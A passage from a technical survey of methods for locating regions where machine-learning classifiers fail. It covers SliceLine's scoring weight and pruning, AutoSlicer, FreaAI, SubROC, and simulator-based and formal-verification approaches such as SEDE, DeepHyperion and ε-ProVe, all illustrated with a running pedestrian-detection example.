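The weight $\alpha$, which is unrelated to PRIM's peeling fraction, sets how strongly the score rewards a high error rate relative to how strongly it penalizes small size. The whole dataset always scores zero. SliceLine returns the $K$ highest-scoring slices that score above zero and contain a minimum number of cases, by default 32 or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

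The table gives scores for the pedestrian example. For the last slice, we also suppose that 120 of the 600 distant, dark images were taken in rain and that the classifier got 60 of those 120 wrong.

| Slice | Support | Lift | Score at α = 0.6 | Score at α = 0.9 | Score at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 24.5% | 2.0 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Dark and distant | 6% | 6 | −3.3 | +2.9 | +4.0 |
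| Dark, distant and raining | 1.2% | 10 | −27.5 | −0.1 | +4.4 |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, SliceLine would report none of these. At 0.9 it would report the pedestrian box but not the rain slice, where the classifier fails half the time. At 0.95 it would rank the rain slice first. The data are the same in all three columns, so whether SliceLine reports a small, dangerous slice can depend on $\alpha$, which has no obvious right value.

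Multiplying the score by the support shows what the weight does. A slice scores above zero only if

$$\text{coverage} > \frac{(1-\alpha) + (2\alpha - 1)\times\text{support}}{\alpha} .$$

Under this score, a slice must therefore contain a minimum share of all errors, however high its error rate. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the share must be more than 5.3%, which is at least 27 of the 500 errors in the pedestrian data. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it must be more than two thirds.

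At $\alpha = 0.5$, a slice would need coverage above 100% to qualify, which is impossible. Sagadeeva and Boehm call 0.5 the balanced setting and list it as their algorithm's default, though most of their experiments use 0.95. Anyone who ran the printed algorithm with its default would get an empty list and might conclude that the classifier has no weak spots.

### How the pruning stays exact

A candidate slice cannot have more cases or more errors than any of its parents, so SliceLine takes the smallest size and the smallest number of errors among the parents as limits. It then works out the highest score that any slice within those limits could have. This takes only a few calculations, because for a fixed number of errors the score either rises or falls steadily with size, so the maximum lies at one end of the allowed range or at the size where every case is an error. If this highest possible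 score is zero or less, or no higher than the score of the $K$-th best slice found so far, SliceLine discards the candidate and all the narrower slices built from it.

For example, suppose 150 pedestrian images show snow and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong. At $\alpha = 0.95$, no slice with at most 150 images and 20 errors can score above −1.7, so SliceLine can skip "snow and dark", "snow and distant" and every other conjunction that includes snow without counting their images. The bound never underestimates a score, so pruning cannot remove a slice that belongs in the final list. SliceLine also removes snow itself, although its error rate of 13% is nearly three times the average.

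The search builds level $L$ by joining pairs of surviving slices from level $L-1$ that share all but one condition. It can form the same three-condition slice in three ways, so it removes duplicates. It also drops any candidate with a missing parent, since whatever ruled out the parent rules out the candidate too. SliceLine evaluates the remaining candidates by storing the data as a table of zeros and ones, with one column per bin or category, and multiplying it by a similar table of candidates. Each entry in the product is the number of a slice's conditions that a case meets, and the case belongs to the slice if that number equals $L$. Existing software for large matrix calculations can then do most of the computation.

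Sagadeeva and Boehm tested SliceLine on public datasets, with ten equally wide bins for each numeric feature:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Columns of zeros and ones | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 32,561 | 14 | 162 | 12 |
| Covtype | 581,012 | 54 | 188 | 3 or 4 |
| KDD98 | 95,412 | 469 | 8,378 | 3 or 4 |
| USCensus | 2,458,285 | 68 | 378 | 3 or 4 |
| Criteo (one day) | 192,215,183 | 39 | 75,573,541 | 6 |

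The search ran out of candidates by itself only on Adult. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to set a limit on the next three datasets. Covtype and USCensus contain groups of correlated features, so adding a condition often removes hardly any cases, and the minimum size rules out few candidates. On Criteo, only 209 of the 75.6 million single conditions held for enough cases, and a cluster of machines searched six levels in 42 minutes.

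SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search three levels on Adult. Slice Finder had taken over 100 seconds on the same data, but on different hardware and for a different problem. The implementation matters at least as much as the algorithm, since Sagadeeva and Boehm's own version of SliceLine in R took 200 seconds. Their experiments measure speed, pruning and scores, but not whether the slices reappear in new data.

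### Repeated and partial searches

Developers often respond to a bad slice by collecting more data for it, retraining the model and searching again. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, in *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, found that the repeated searches had become the slowest part of this loop. Their 2025 version keeps the sizes and errors of slices from the previous run. It first scores the old top slices on the new data, which sets a high threshold for pruning from the start. It also skips slices that were too small before and have gained no cases. The results are meant to match a full search, and the paper reports running times up to ten times shorter. A more aggressive shortcut is off by default because it could miss slices that have only just become large enough.

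Liu, Rosen and Suganthan (2022), in *AutoSlicer*, give up completeness to handle larger searches. Their system expands the slices with the lowest p-values first, on the assumption that a slice that is almost significantly bad is more likely to contain one that is. With up to three conditions per slice, the results were:

| Dataset | Strategy | Significant slices found | Slices evaluated | Processor time (hours) |
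|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All candidates | 317 | 30,000 | 47 |
| Electricity | Priority order | 302 | 15,114 | 15 |
| Census | All candidates | 303 | 63,861 | 114 |
| Census | Priority order | 374 | 30,308 | 14 |

The priority search found more slices on the census data than the complete search did because each run draws random resamples for its significance tests. On two larger datasets, only the priority search finished within eight hours. Its assumption holds for the pedestrian box because "dark" and "distant" each have a raised error rate. The assumption would fail for two conditions that are harmful only in combination, and PRIM's early peels also fail in that case.

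### Decision trees and rule learners

Each leaf of a decision tree is a box, even when the path to it tests the same feature twice, because the tests merge into one range. For example, one census path in Chung and colleagues' results required a capital gain of at least 7,298 and then of less than 8,614.

C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993, chooses each split by how much it reduces *entropy*, a measure in bits of how uncertain the outcome is. It divides the reduction by the entropy of the split itself to avoid favouring features with many values. In the pedestrian data, splitting on darkness first reduces entropy by only 0.010 bits per image. Splitting the dark images by distance then reduces it by 0.089 bits. If an irrelevant feature happens to reduce entropy by 0.011 bits at the root, the tree may split on that feature instead and never reach the more useful split on distance.

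PART, which Eibe Frank and Ian Witten introduced in 1998, extracts rules one at a time from partial C4.5 trees. It turns the leaf that covers the most cases into a rule, discards the rest of the tree, removes the cases the rule covers, and grows a new partial tree from the remaining cases. As with PRIM's covering, later rules apply only to cases that earlier ones did not cover.

Both algorithms aim to predict a class, so they can miss the pedestrian box for the same reason as a CART classification tree. A user can ignore the predictions and read the error counts in each leaf, or give each error a weight of 19 so that the errors together weigh as much as the 9,500 correct cases. The errors in the box then outweigh the correct cases there by about eight to one.

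*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) largely avoids the problem at the root of the tree. It fits a separate small tree to the error indicator for every set of one, two or three features, which makes 469 trees for a dataset with 14 features. It then keeps the nodes with many failures, regardless of how well each tree predicts. Distance and light therefore get a tree to themselves, where no other feature can take the first split.

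For single numeric features, FreaAI has another procedure that needs no bins. It finds the shortest range that holds, say, 90% of the cases, shrinks it to hold 85%, and compares the model's accuracy on the two ranges. If accuracy falls, the smaller range is a candidate. If accuracy rises, the model must be less accurate on at least one of the removed strips than on the remaining range, so FreaAI examines both strips.

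Ackerman and colleagues trained a random forest on each of seven test problems, three of which use the same recordings of frog calls with different labels. The table shows how many slices with one or two features passed their significance filter. The number of errors is calculated from the accuracy.

| Test problem | Test cases | Accuracy | Errors (approx.) | Slices from shrinking ranges | Slices from trees |
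|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14,653 | 85.2% | 2,170 | 107 | 306 |
| Avila | 6,169 | 97.9% | 130 | 46 | 773 |
| Frogs, family | 2,159 | 98.0% | 43 | 429 | 1,378 |
| Frogs, genus | 2,159 | 96.7% | 71 | 699 | 1,640 |
| Frogs, species | 2,159 | 96.9% | 67 | 633 | 1,470 |
| German credit | 300 | 76.3% | 71 | 32 | 185 |
| ProPublica | 1,852 | 74.2% | 480 | 11 | 23 |

The frog family classifier made about 43 mistakes, and the trees produced 1,378 descriptions of where those mistakes occur. Most of these must describe the same few errors in different ways, and Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet decided how to rank or combine the descriptions. Larger slices are not necessarily more important. On Adult, the slice of people aged 33 to 64 contains 58% of the test cases and has an extremely small p-value, but its lift is only 1.4. A slice of 141 people in one class of work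 who work 40 to 43 hours a week has a lift of 2.2.

### Searching on AUC instead of errors

An error indicator depends on the score threshold above which the classifier predicts "pedestrian", so lowering the threshold changes the errors and may change the boxes. SubROC, by Siegl and colleagues, avoids choosing a threshold by searching on the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It scores a slice by how far its AUC falls below that of the whole dataset, multiplied by two adjustable factors that favour large slices and slices with similar numbers of positive and negative cases, respectively.

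Without these factors, the search returns mostly noise. On the census data, its five best slices held 25 people on average, just above the minimum of 20, and only one of the five passed a significance test on separate data. With both factors, plus filters for redundancy and significance, all five passed and the average size was 6,753, but the average gap in AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.05. As with the weight in SliceLine, SubROC users have to choose between small, very bad slices and large, slightly bad ones.

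Pruning is harder with AUC than with errors. If a slice contains even one positive case ranked below a negative one, some subset of it has an AUC of zero, so the AUC bound on its subslices is almost useless for pruning. The bound on the size and balance factors is more useful. With both factors at full weight, pruning made the AUC search 8.4 times faster on Adult and 6.4 times faster on the census data, but at low weights it barely sped up the search.

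To test whether SubROC finds a known weakness, Siegl and colleagues reversed a classifier's ranking for 54 people in the Adult data, which lowered the AUC in that slice from 0.90 to 0.10. With the two factors on, the top slices in the AUC search closely matched the planted one. The basic search missed it, as did searches that used two other standard ranking measures, even with the factors on, because a slice's size or class balance strongly affects those measures.

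AUC can also miss failures that an error search would catch. Suppose that in the dark a classifier's scores for pedestrians drop from 0.9 to 0.4 and its scores for empty scenes from 0.3 to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5 it misses every pedestrian, but it still ranks all of them above the empty scenes, so the AUC in the slice is 1. The balance factor can hide failures too, since it cuts the night slice's score to about a twentieth if pedestrians appear in only 5% of night images. For a deployed system with a fixed threshold, searching for errors at that threshold is safer, and an AUC search is a useful addition.

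### Short and alternative descriptions

Bach (2024), in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, hands the whole search to a solver, a general program for problems stated as equations and logical conditions. The unknowns are a lower and an upper bound for each feature, plus a yes-or-no variable for each case that is true exactly when the case lies within all the bounds. The solver maximises *weighted relative accuracy*,

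$$\text{WRAcc} = \text{support} \times (\text{density} - \text{overall error rate}) ,$$

if one puts the error indicator in place of Bach's class labels. The pedestrian box scores $0.06 \times 0.25 = 0.015$, and the rain slice $0.012 \times 0.45 = 0.0054$. This measure therefore prefers the larger box, and has no weight for the user to adjust.

A solver needs no bins, and users can add conditions that would require changes to an ordinary search algorithm. They can limit the number of restricted dimensions, or require an *alternative description*, a box that contains much the same cases as a given one but uses different features. If a search returns "camera 3 and motorway", the alternative might be "over 40 metres and under 10 lux". When two descriptions fit almost the same images, the engineer cannot tell from the test data which one matters, and knows to collect images that satisfy only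 one of them.

Both conditions make finding the best box NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Bach compared the solver with PRIM and other heuristic searches on 27 datasets. The solver was 10 to 100 times slower, and its boxes were about as good. The heuristics sometimes did better on held-out data because the solver overfitted more. Boxes limited to a few features were almost as good as unrestricted ones and overfitted less. The targets were class labels, so the comparison tests search in general rather than the search for classifier errors, which may be noisier.

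### What binning hides

Slice Finder's lattice search and SliceLine allow only one bin per feature in each slice. If the bins are ten metres wide, neither method can test "over 40 metres" as a single condition. They test 40 to 50 metres, 50 to 60 metres and so on separately, and each of these slices is too small to show the full extent of the problem.

Equally wide bins work very badly for some features. Illuminance runs from almost zero at night to about 100,000 lux in direct sunlight, so the lowest of ten equal bins covers 0 to 10,000 lux. Night scenes then share a bin with overcast afternoons, and no search on those bins can isolate a failure region below 10 lux. A logarithmic scale would help, as would the bins Liu and colleagues use, which each hold a tenth of the cases.

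Equal numbers of cases per bin solve this problem but can still break up a region. In the pedestrian example, each condition covers about a quarter of the images, or two and a half bins out of ten. Four combinations of a light bin and a distance bin lie wholly inside the failure region. Each holds about 100 images and 30 errors, so its lift is 6, the same as for the whole box. But its score at $\alpha = 0.95$ is

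$$0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 99 = -0.2 .$$

Chance then determines whether SliceLine reports any of the four. It would report the darkest tenth and the most distant tenth of the images separately, each with a score of about +0.5, and the interaction might go unnoticed. With four bins per feature, the images in both the darkest quarter and the most distant quarter form a slice that almost matches the box and scores +3.8. Finer bins describe the edges more precisely but make the search less sensitive, so running it with several bin widths is worthwhile.

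A user can also add overlapping conditions, such as "under 10 lux", "under 100 lux" and "under 1,000 lux", as separate yes-or-no features. This restores open-ended ranges but adds many strongly correlated columns, the kind that stopped SliceLine after three or four levels on USCensus. Chung and colleagues list better binning and the merging of slices as future work. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) avoids fixed bins by learning interval rules through gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps. The method looks for regions where two groups differ, and it can also compare the errors of two models. It is therefore useful when an update improves a classifier's average performance but makes it worse in some regions.

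### Comparison with PRIM

None of these papers compares PRIM with SliceLine on a classifier's errors, so the table describes how the methods work, not how they performed in a common test.

| | PRIM | Decision tree | SliceLine | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed to find the best box | No | No | Yes, within its bins and level limit | Yes, if it finishes |
| Where edges can lie | At quantiles of the current box | At any observed value | At bin edges set in advance | At any observed value |
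| Range wider than one bin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Several regions | One after another, removing cases each time | Never overlapping | May overlap heavily | One at a time, or alternatives for the same cases |

The number of features affects the amount of computation less than one might expect. PRIM tries two cuts per numeric feature at each step, so 55 peels on a dataset with 469 features take about 52,000 evaluations. SliceLine evaluated about 39,000 slices on levels 2 and 3 of USCensus, which has 68 features. Exhaustive search becomes computationally demanding as the number of conditions per slice grows, especially when features are correlated. PRIM can produce a box with six conditions almost as easily as one with two, although many of those six may be noise.

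SliceLine's list can contain several overlapping versions of one region, which push a second region out of the top four or ten. PRIM's covering avoids this, but it distorts the density of later boxes. SubROC's filter for redundant slices is a compromise. It subtracts from each slice's score the best score among its more general versions, so the result is positive only if the slice outscores all of them.

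Bach's results suggest that a guaranteed optimum adds little to the quality of the boxes, but it makes a search that finds nothing more informative. PRIM may find nothing because it made a wrong cut early on, whereas if SliceLine finds nothing, no slice with the given bins, minimum size, weight and number of conditions scores above zero on that dataset. An engineer can put that statement in a safety report, provided that the report also lists all the settings. With ten bins per feature and $\alpha = 0.95$, a search over pairs of light and distance bins could easily find nothing in the pedestrian data, although the classifier gets 30% of the distant, dark images wrong.

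## Searching with new inputs: simulators, generators and verified boxes

PRIM, SliceLine and the other searches described so far can only search cases that have already been collected. The pedestrian data contain 120 dark, distant images taken in rain. If only three of them also have a dirty lens, no search can determine how well the classifier performs with a dirty lens on dark, wet nights. High accuracy adds to the problem because it leaves fewer mistakes to search. A network that reads handwritten digits with 99.8% accuracy makes about 20 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, or about two per digit, which is too few to fit a box.

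One remedy is to make new cases. A driving simulator can render a pedestrian at 50 metres and 5 lux any number of times, and each image is correctly labelled because the program placed the pedestrian there. The simulator's settings, such as distance and lamp position, also provide the axes for a box. REDS only predicts the outcomes of its new points, whereas an engineer can run the actual classifier on every simulated image. Another remedy, possible for some networks and some requirements, is to work out how a network behaves throughout a box, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

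### From real failures to simulator settings

A search that uses only a simulator finds conditions under which a network fails on simulated images, which may differ from those under which it fails in use. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) therefore starts from real images that a network got wrong. Its method, SEDE, searches for simulator settings that reproduce those failures and then describes the settings with rules.

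They tested SEDE on three driver-monitoring networks, which they studied with the company IEE Sensing. Two of the networks sort the pose of a driver's head into nine classes, such as "turned left" or "looking up". The third locates 27 points on the face, and its output counts as correct if the average error is less than 4 pixels. All three learned mostly from simulated faces, then went through a round of training that included real ones. One head-pose network and the face-point network used a simple simulator with 13 settings, and the other head-pose network used a more realistic one with 23.

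SEDE has four steps:

1. **Group the failures.** For each real image that the network got wrong, SEDE calculates how much each neuron in one layer contributed to the output. It clusters images with similar patterns of contributions, on the assumption that they failed for the same reason. This produced 31 clusters across the three networks.
2. **Search for simulated versions.** A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising candidates, looks for settings whose images resemble those in a cluster.
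3. **Learn rules.** The rule learner PART separates the settings that led to failures from those that did not.
4. **Retrain.** SEDE generates new images that satisfy the rules, 50 per cluster in the experiments, and adds them to the training data.

In the second step, resemblance depends on how the network processes an image. Let $d$ be the distance between two patterns of contributions and $m$ the most central image of a cluster $C$. A simulated image $x$ belongs to the cluster if

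$$\frac{d(x, m)}{\max_{y \in C} d(y, m)} \le 1 ,$$

which means that it is no further from the centre than the most distant real image in the cluster.

SEDE runs three searches per cluster. It first looks for 25 images that belong to the cluster and otherwise differ as much as possible, so that the rules don't pick up an accidental similarity such as eye colour. It then looks near each of these images for one that the network gets wrong. Finally, it looks for a similar image that the network gets right. PART uses these pairs to locate the edge of the region. The simple simulator takes 20 seconds per image and the realistic one takes 100, so the searches took about 80 hours and 400 hours in total, respectively.

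An engineer has to read PART's rules in order. Fahmy and colleagues give an example in which five rules reduce to two boxes. The first rule predicts that the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees. Read together, the rules also predict failure if the head is turned by 13.34 to 50.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60 degrees.

PART leaves out any setting that does not separate failures from successes. For instance, if every image in a cluster shows someone looking up, the matching successes probably will too, so the rules will leave that setting out. SEDE therefore adds a range for each omitted setting, from the lowest to the highest value among the failing images. Each box then restricts all 13 or 23 settings, which makes it hard to read. The added ranges may also be too narrow. The range of 25 random values covers about 92% of the full range on average, so adding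 ranges for ten irrelevant settings would shrink the box to about 45% of the true region. SEDE's preference for varied images should reduce this effect.

Fahmy and colleagues tested the rules by generating 500 new images for each of the 26 clusters that had usable ones. The lift here is measured against random simulated images.

| Network | Errors on random simulated images | Errors in the regions found | Lift |
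|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 13.0% | 20.2% to 93.8% | 1.6 to 7.2 |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 14.8% | 33.4% to 66.0% | 2.3 to 4.5 |
| Face points, simple simulator | 56.8% | 60.8% to 98.0% | 1.1 to 1.7 |

The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 clusters. A simulator makes this check easy because it can generate new held-out data for any box. But these figures show only that the boxes are failure regions for simulated faces.

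The evidence from real images comes from retraining. The table shows accuracy on real test images before and after retraining with equal numbers of added simulated images from three sources. "Nearest to clusters" means the random simulated images that most resembled the failure clusters.

| Network | Before | Random images | Nearest to clusters | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
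| Head pose, realistic simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Face points, simple simulator | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

SEDE's images helped most in all three cases, but the size of the gains is less certain. Fahmy and colleagues retrained each network three times and kept the version that did best on the test images. They did this for every method, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gains. The test images were also not held-out data, because the failures SEDE was meant to reproduce came from them. For head pose, all 500 test images show the same person.

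### A map whose cells are boxes

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues define the boxes before searching for failures. They divide each feature's range into bins, up to 25 in their experiments, and lay out two features as a grid called a *feature map*. Each cell is a box that covers one bin of each feature. Their tool, also called DeepHyperion, then searches each cell for the input on which the system does worst.

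For handwritten digits, the search represents each image as a set of smooth curves. It picks a random filled cell, slightly shifts the control points of the curves in its image, and redraws the digit. It then measures the new image's features to find which cell it belongs in. The score is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other, so a negative score means a mistake. If the cell is empty or holds an image with a higher score, the search stores the new image there. Choosing cells at random keeps the search from focusing only on the first weakness it finds.

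Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was 99.8% accurate, starting from 900 images of the digit 5. With brightness and slant as the two features, DeepHyperion produced an average of 7,292 misclassified images in an hour. DLFuzz, an earlier tool that changes individual pixels, found 111 in the same time. DeepHyperion's map of the two features also showed, for example, that thin digits leaning to the left were very likely to be misclassified.

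A cell's failure probability on this map is the share of inputs generated for it that caused a failure. DeepHyperion keeps the worst input in each cell and makes new ones from it, so this share is probably much higher than the density of failures in natural handwriting with the same features. To be highlighted, a cell needs an observed share above 0.8 and a confidence interval whose lower end is above 0.65. This threshold is also easy to reach, since eight failures out of eight are enough with a standard 95% interval.

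Changing an input can also change its correct label. Zohdinasab and colleagues note that the classifier did poorly on bold 5s whose stroke partly closed into a circle, because they could pass for a 6 or a 9. If a person would also read the image as a 6, the classifier has not made a mistake. A simulator that places a pedestrian in a scene avoids this problem, except when the scene is so dark or foggy that nobody could see the pedestrian.

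They also tested a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. The maps showed clear failure regions when at least one feature described how the car drove, such as its average position in the lane or how much its steering varied. A map based on the number of turns and the sharpest bend had no cells with a high failure probability. This makes the maps less useful for defining an operational design domain, because an operator can rule out roads with sharp bends in advance but can't tell that the car will drive near the edge of its lane until it does, when it is already close to failing.

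DeepHyperion draws its digits from curves, which are a simple *generator*, a program that turns a short list of numbers into an input for the classifier. Neural networks that produce realistic images can do the same for scenes that are hard to model by hand. A box in the space of these numbers is a candidate failure region, but the numbers usually have no stated meaning, so the box may be no easier to interpret than a cluster.

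### Treating the boundary as probabilistic

A map cell in which 80% of inputs fail still contains some safe inputs. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* that such mixed regions are normal for autonomous systems. Simulators have random elements, such as pedestrian movement in the driving simulator CARLA, and neural networks can give very different outputs for two similar inputs. Sharifi and colleagues therefore assign every point a probability of being safe and search for the boundary between mostly safe and mostly unsafe regions.

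A search needs more simulations when the same scenario can end differently from run to run. If a scenario leads to a collision in 30% of runs, a single run will end without one 70% of the time, and ten runs will all pass about 3% of the time. A search that runs each scenario once and marks it as safe or unsafe will mislabel many points near a failure region. PRIM can average over some of this noise, but a method that assumes a sharp edge may build a complicated set of small boxes to fit the noise.

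MLCSHE looks for combinations of a driving scenario and a component's behaviour that lead to a violation, such as coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. There are too many combinations to search directly, so MLCSHE evolves two populations, one of scenarios and one of behaviours, and scores each member by pairing it with selected members of the other population. The score depends on how far the pair seems to lie from the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, given the probability of safe outcomes in the region around it. In tests with CARLA and a driving system called Pylot, MLCSHE found significantly more distinct parts of the boundary than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm with the same budget. The search aims for points close to the boundary, so an engineer who wants boxes would still have to fit rules to those points.

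### Listing every safe box

Simulation can show that a network failed on certain inputs, but it cannot test every input in a box. *Formal verification* tries to prove a statement about all of them. The user supplies a *property*, which is a range of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet throughout that range. An ordinary verifier reports only whether a violation exists, so a network that violates the property in a tiny corner of the range gets the same result as one that violates it across half the range.

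Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, define a more informative problem. Let $D$ be the range of inputs and $g(x)$ a number that is at least zero exactly when the output for input $x$ satisfies the condition. The task is to find the whole safe set

$$\Gamma = \{x \in D : g(x) \ge 0\} .$$

The unsafe set is the rest of $D$, and the same methods apply to it.

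Listing all of a network's safe regions is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Marzari and colleagues had earlier proved that counting a network's violations is #P-hard. Listing the safe regions can't be easier, because adding up their sizes also solves the counting problem. Computer scientists do not expect any method to solve such problems exactly in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Even for a small network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes, an exact method took 234 minutes to measure the safe set.

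Marzari and colleagues' method, ε-ProVe, gives up exactness and works as follows:

```
input: network, input range D, condition g(x) >= 0,
       number of samples n, smallest side length epsilon

undecided = [D]
while undecided is not empty
    take a box A from undecided
    draw n random points from A and run the network on each
    if every point satisfies the condition
        add A to the safe list
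    else if every point violates it
        add A to the unsafe list
    else if the sides of A are longer than epsilon
        cut A in half along one feature
        add both halves to undecided
    else
        leave A off both lists
```

The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks on *tolerance limits*. Suppose that less than a share $R$ of a box is safe. A random point then lands in the safe part with a probability below $R$, and $n$ independent points all do so with a probability below $R^n$. If all $n$ points satisfy the condition, one can therefore say that at least a share $R$ of the box is safe, with confidence

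$$\alpha = 1 - R^n .$$

To be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of a box is safe, one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - 0.999)}{\ln 0.999} \approx 6{,}904.3 ,$$

so 6,905 samples without a violation are enough. This covers one box. For the statement to hold for $m$ boxes at once, each needs $n \ge \ln(1 - \alpha^{1/m}) / \ln R$ samples, which comes to about 16,100 for 10,000 boxes. In their experiments, Marzari and colleagues settled for $R = 99.5\%$ and used 3,500 samples per box, enough for 10,000 boxes at 99.9% confidence.

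The table shows the results for four networks. The third guides a robot around obstacles, and the fourth is part of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The true share comes from the exact method for the two small networks and is estimated from a million random points for the other two.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share listed as safe | True share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
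| Small test network 1 | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Small test network 2 | 2 | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 26.9 s |

ε-ProVe missed little of the safe set and was very fast. Its boxes serve a different purpose from PRIM's, however. A monitoring program can check whether the current input lies in one of 2,462 boxes, but an engineer cannot read them as a description of when the network works.

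The number of samples does not depend on the number of inputs, which makes the method practical but the guarantee easy to misread. In a box with 22 inputs, the guarantee permits violations in 0.1% of the volume, and these could fill a smaller box that spans 73% of every side, since $0.73^{22} \approx 0.001$. The guarantee also does not protect against someone who deliberately looks for violations.

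Marzari and colleagues also prove that the safe list will cover most of the safe set, provided that the set is not too scattered and $R > 1 - \varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and each input runs from 0 to 1. With five inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $R$ must exceed 99.999%, which takes about 690,000 samples for a single box. For larger networks, the comparison with random sampling in the table is better evidence of coverage than the theorem.

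### Boxes with no exceptions

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) allow no violations inside a safe box. They use CROWN, an algorithm that calculates bounds on the network's output over a whole box. If even the worst value within those bounds satisfies the property, so does every input in the box. CROWN's bounds are often wider than the true range of outputs, so some safe boxes remain undecided.

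The aim is to find out how likely the network is to satisfy the property when its inputs follow a known Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, for example because of sensor noise. If the inputs vary independently, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its ranges:

$$P(B) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} P(a_j \le x_j \le b_j) .$$

Li and colleagues call such boxes *probabilistic hulls*. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability that the network behaves safely, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit.

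At each step, the method splits the undecided box with the highest probability. Cutting it in half would often leave both halves undecided, so the method looks for better places to cut. It samples inputs from the box, keeps mainly those whose outputs narrowly satisfy or violate the property, and fits a regression tree to how far each output is from the limit. The leaves of the tree become the new boxes, and CROWN checks each one. The tree only determines where to cut, so a poor tree slows the search but cannot make the result wrong.

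Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on a property that forbids advising "clear of conflict" in certain situations. For one network, the probability of a violation was between 2.8% and 7.7%. Across all nine, the undecided probability ranged from 1.5% to 7.6%, compared with 4.6% to 12.0% for an earlier method called ProbStar. Repeatedly halving the longest side of each box did not finish within two hours on any network.

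The method did less well on two rocket-landing networks with nine inputs each. It left 8% to 65% of the probability undecided, depending on the network and the property, while ProbStar left 36% to 83% undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very quickly with the number of inputs, and that a box that barely touches the boundary can need many cuts. The networks in these experiments all have far fewer inputs than one that takes an image of 60,000 numbers.

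### What the guarantees leave out

Both methods require someone to write the property as a condition on the output over a range of inputs. This is feasible for ACAS Xu, which takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so an engineer can specify ranges for them and say which advice would be wrong. For the pedestrian classifier, the right output depends on whether the image shows a pedestrian. No known formula can determine this from the pixels, so in most cases a person has to label each real image.

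For images, engineers can write a narrower property that requires the classifier to give the same answer for a labelled image and every image in which no pixel differs from it by more than a small amount. These images form a box in the raw input space, but the box covers only tiny changes to one picture, so verifying a thousand such boxes would not show whether the classifier works at 50 metres in the dark.

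A simulator can partly avoid this problem. One can treat the simulator and classifier as a single function that takes settings such as distance and illuminance and returns "right" or "wrong". Wilks's argument relies only on results at random points, so it applies to this function too. Rendering 6,905 images at random settings within a box would take 38 hours with IEE's simple simulator and eight days with the realistic one. If the classifier got them all right, one could be 99.9% confident that it classifies at least 99.9% of the box correctly. Neither Marzari and colleagues nor Fahmy and colleagues tried combining a simulator with Wilks's argument.

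Even then, ε-ProVe would be poor at finding failure regions like the pedestrian box. The classifier gets 30% of those images wrong, and distance and light do not determine which ones. A sample of 3,500 would contain about 1,050 errors, so ε-ProVe would cut the box in half, find the same mixture of errors and correct answers in each half, and keep cutting until the pieces were too small to cut. It would then leave the whole region off both lists. When the features only partly explain the failures, methods that estimate error rates, such as PRIM, or probabilities of being safe, such as MLCSHE, are more suitable.

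The result also depends on the chosen input range, and inputs outside that range have no guarantee. ε-ProVe measures shares of volume, and Li and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution, but neither shows how often an input occurs in real use.

### Simulated and real images

Fahmy and colleagues' results include a rough measurement of the gap between simulated and real images. The table shows each network's accuracy before SEDE retrained it:

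| Network | Simulated test images | Real test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 87.1% | 51.7% | −35.4 points |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 85.2% | 51.0% | −34.2 points |
| Face points, simple simulator | 43.2% | 80.1% | +36.9 points |

The head-pose networks did much worse on real faces than on simulated ones, while the face-point network did much better, so one cannot correct for the gap by assuming that simulated error rates are always too low or always too high. Some of the gap may have little to do with realism, because the two test sets probably contain different mixtures of poses. The simulated images used random settings, whereas the real head-pose images show one person moving their head.

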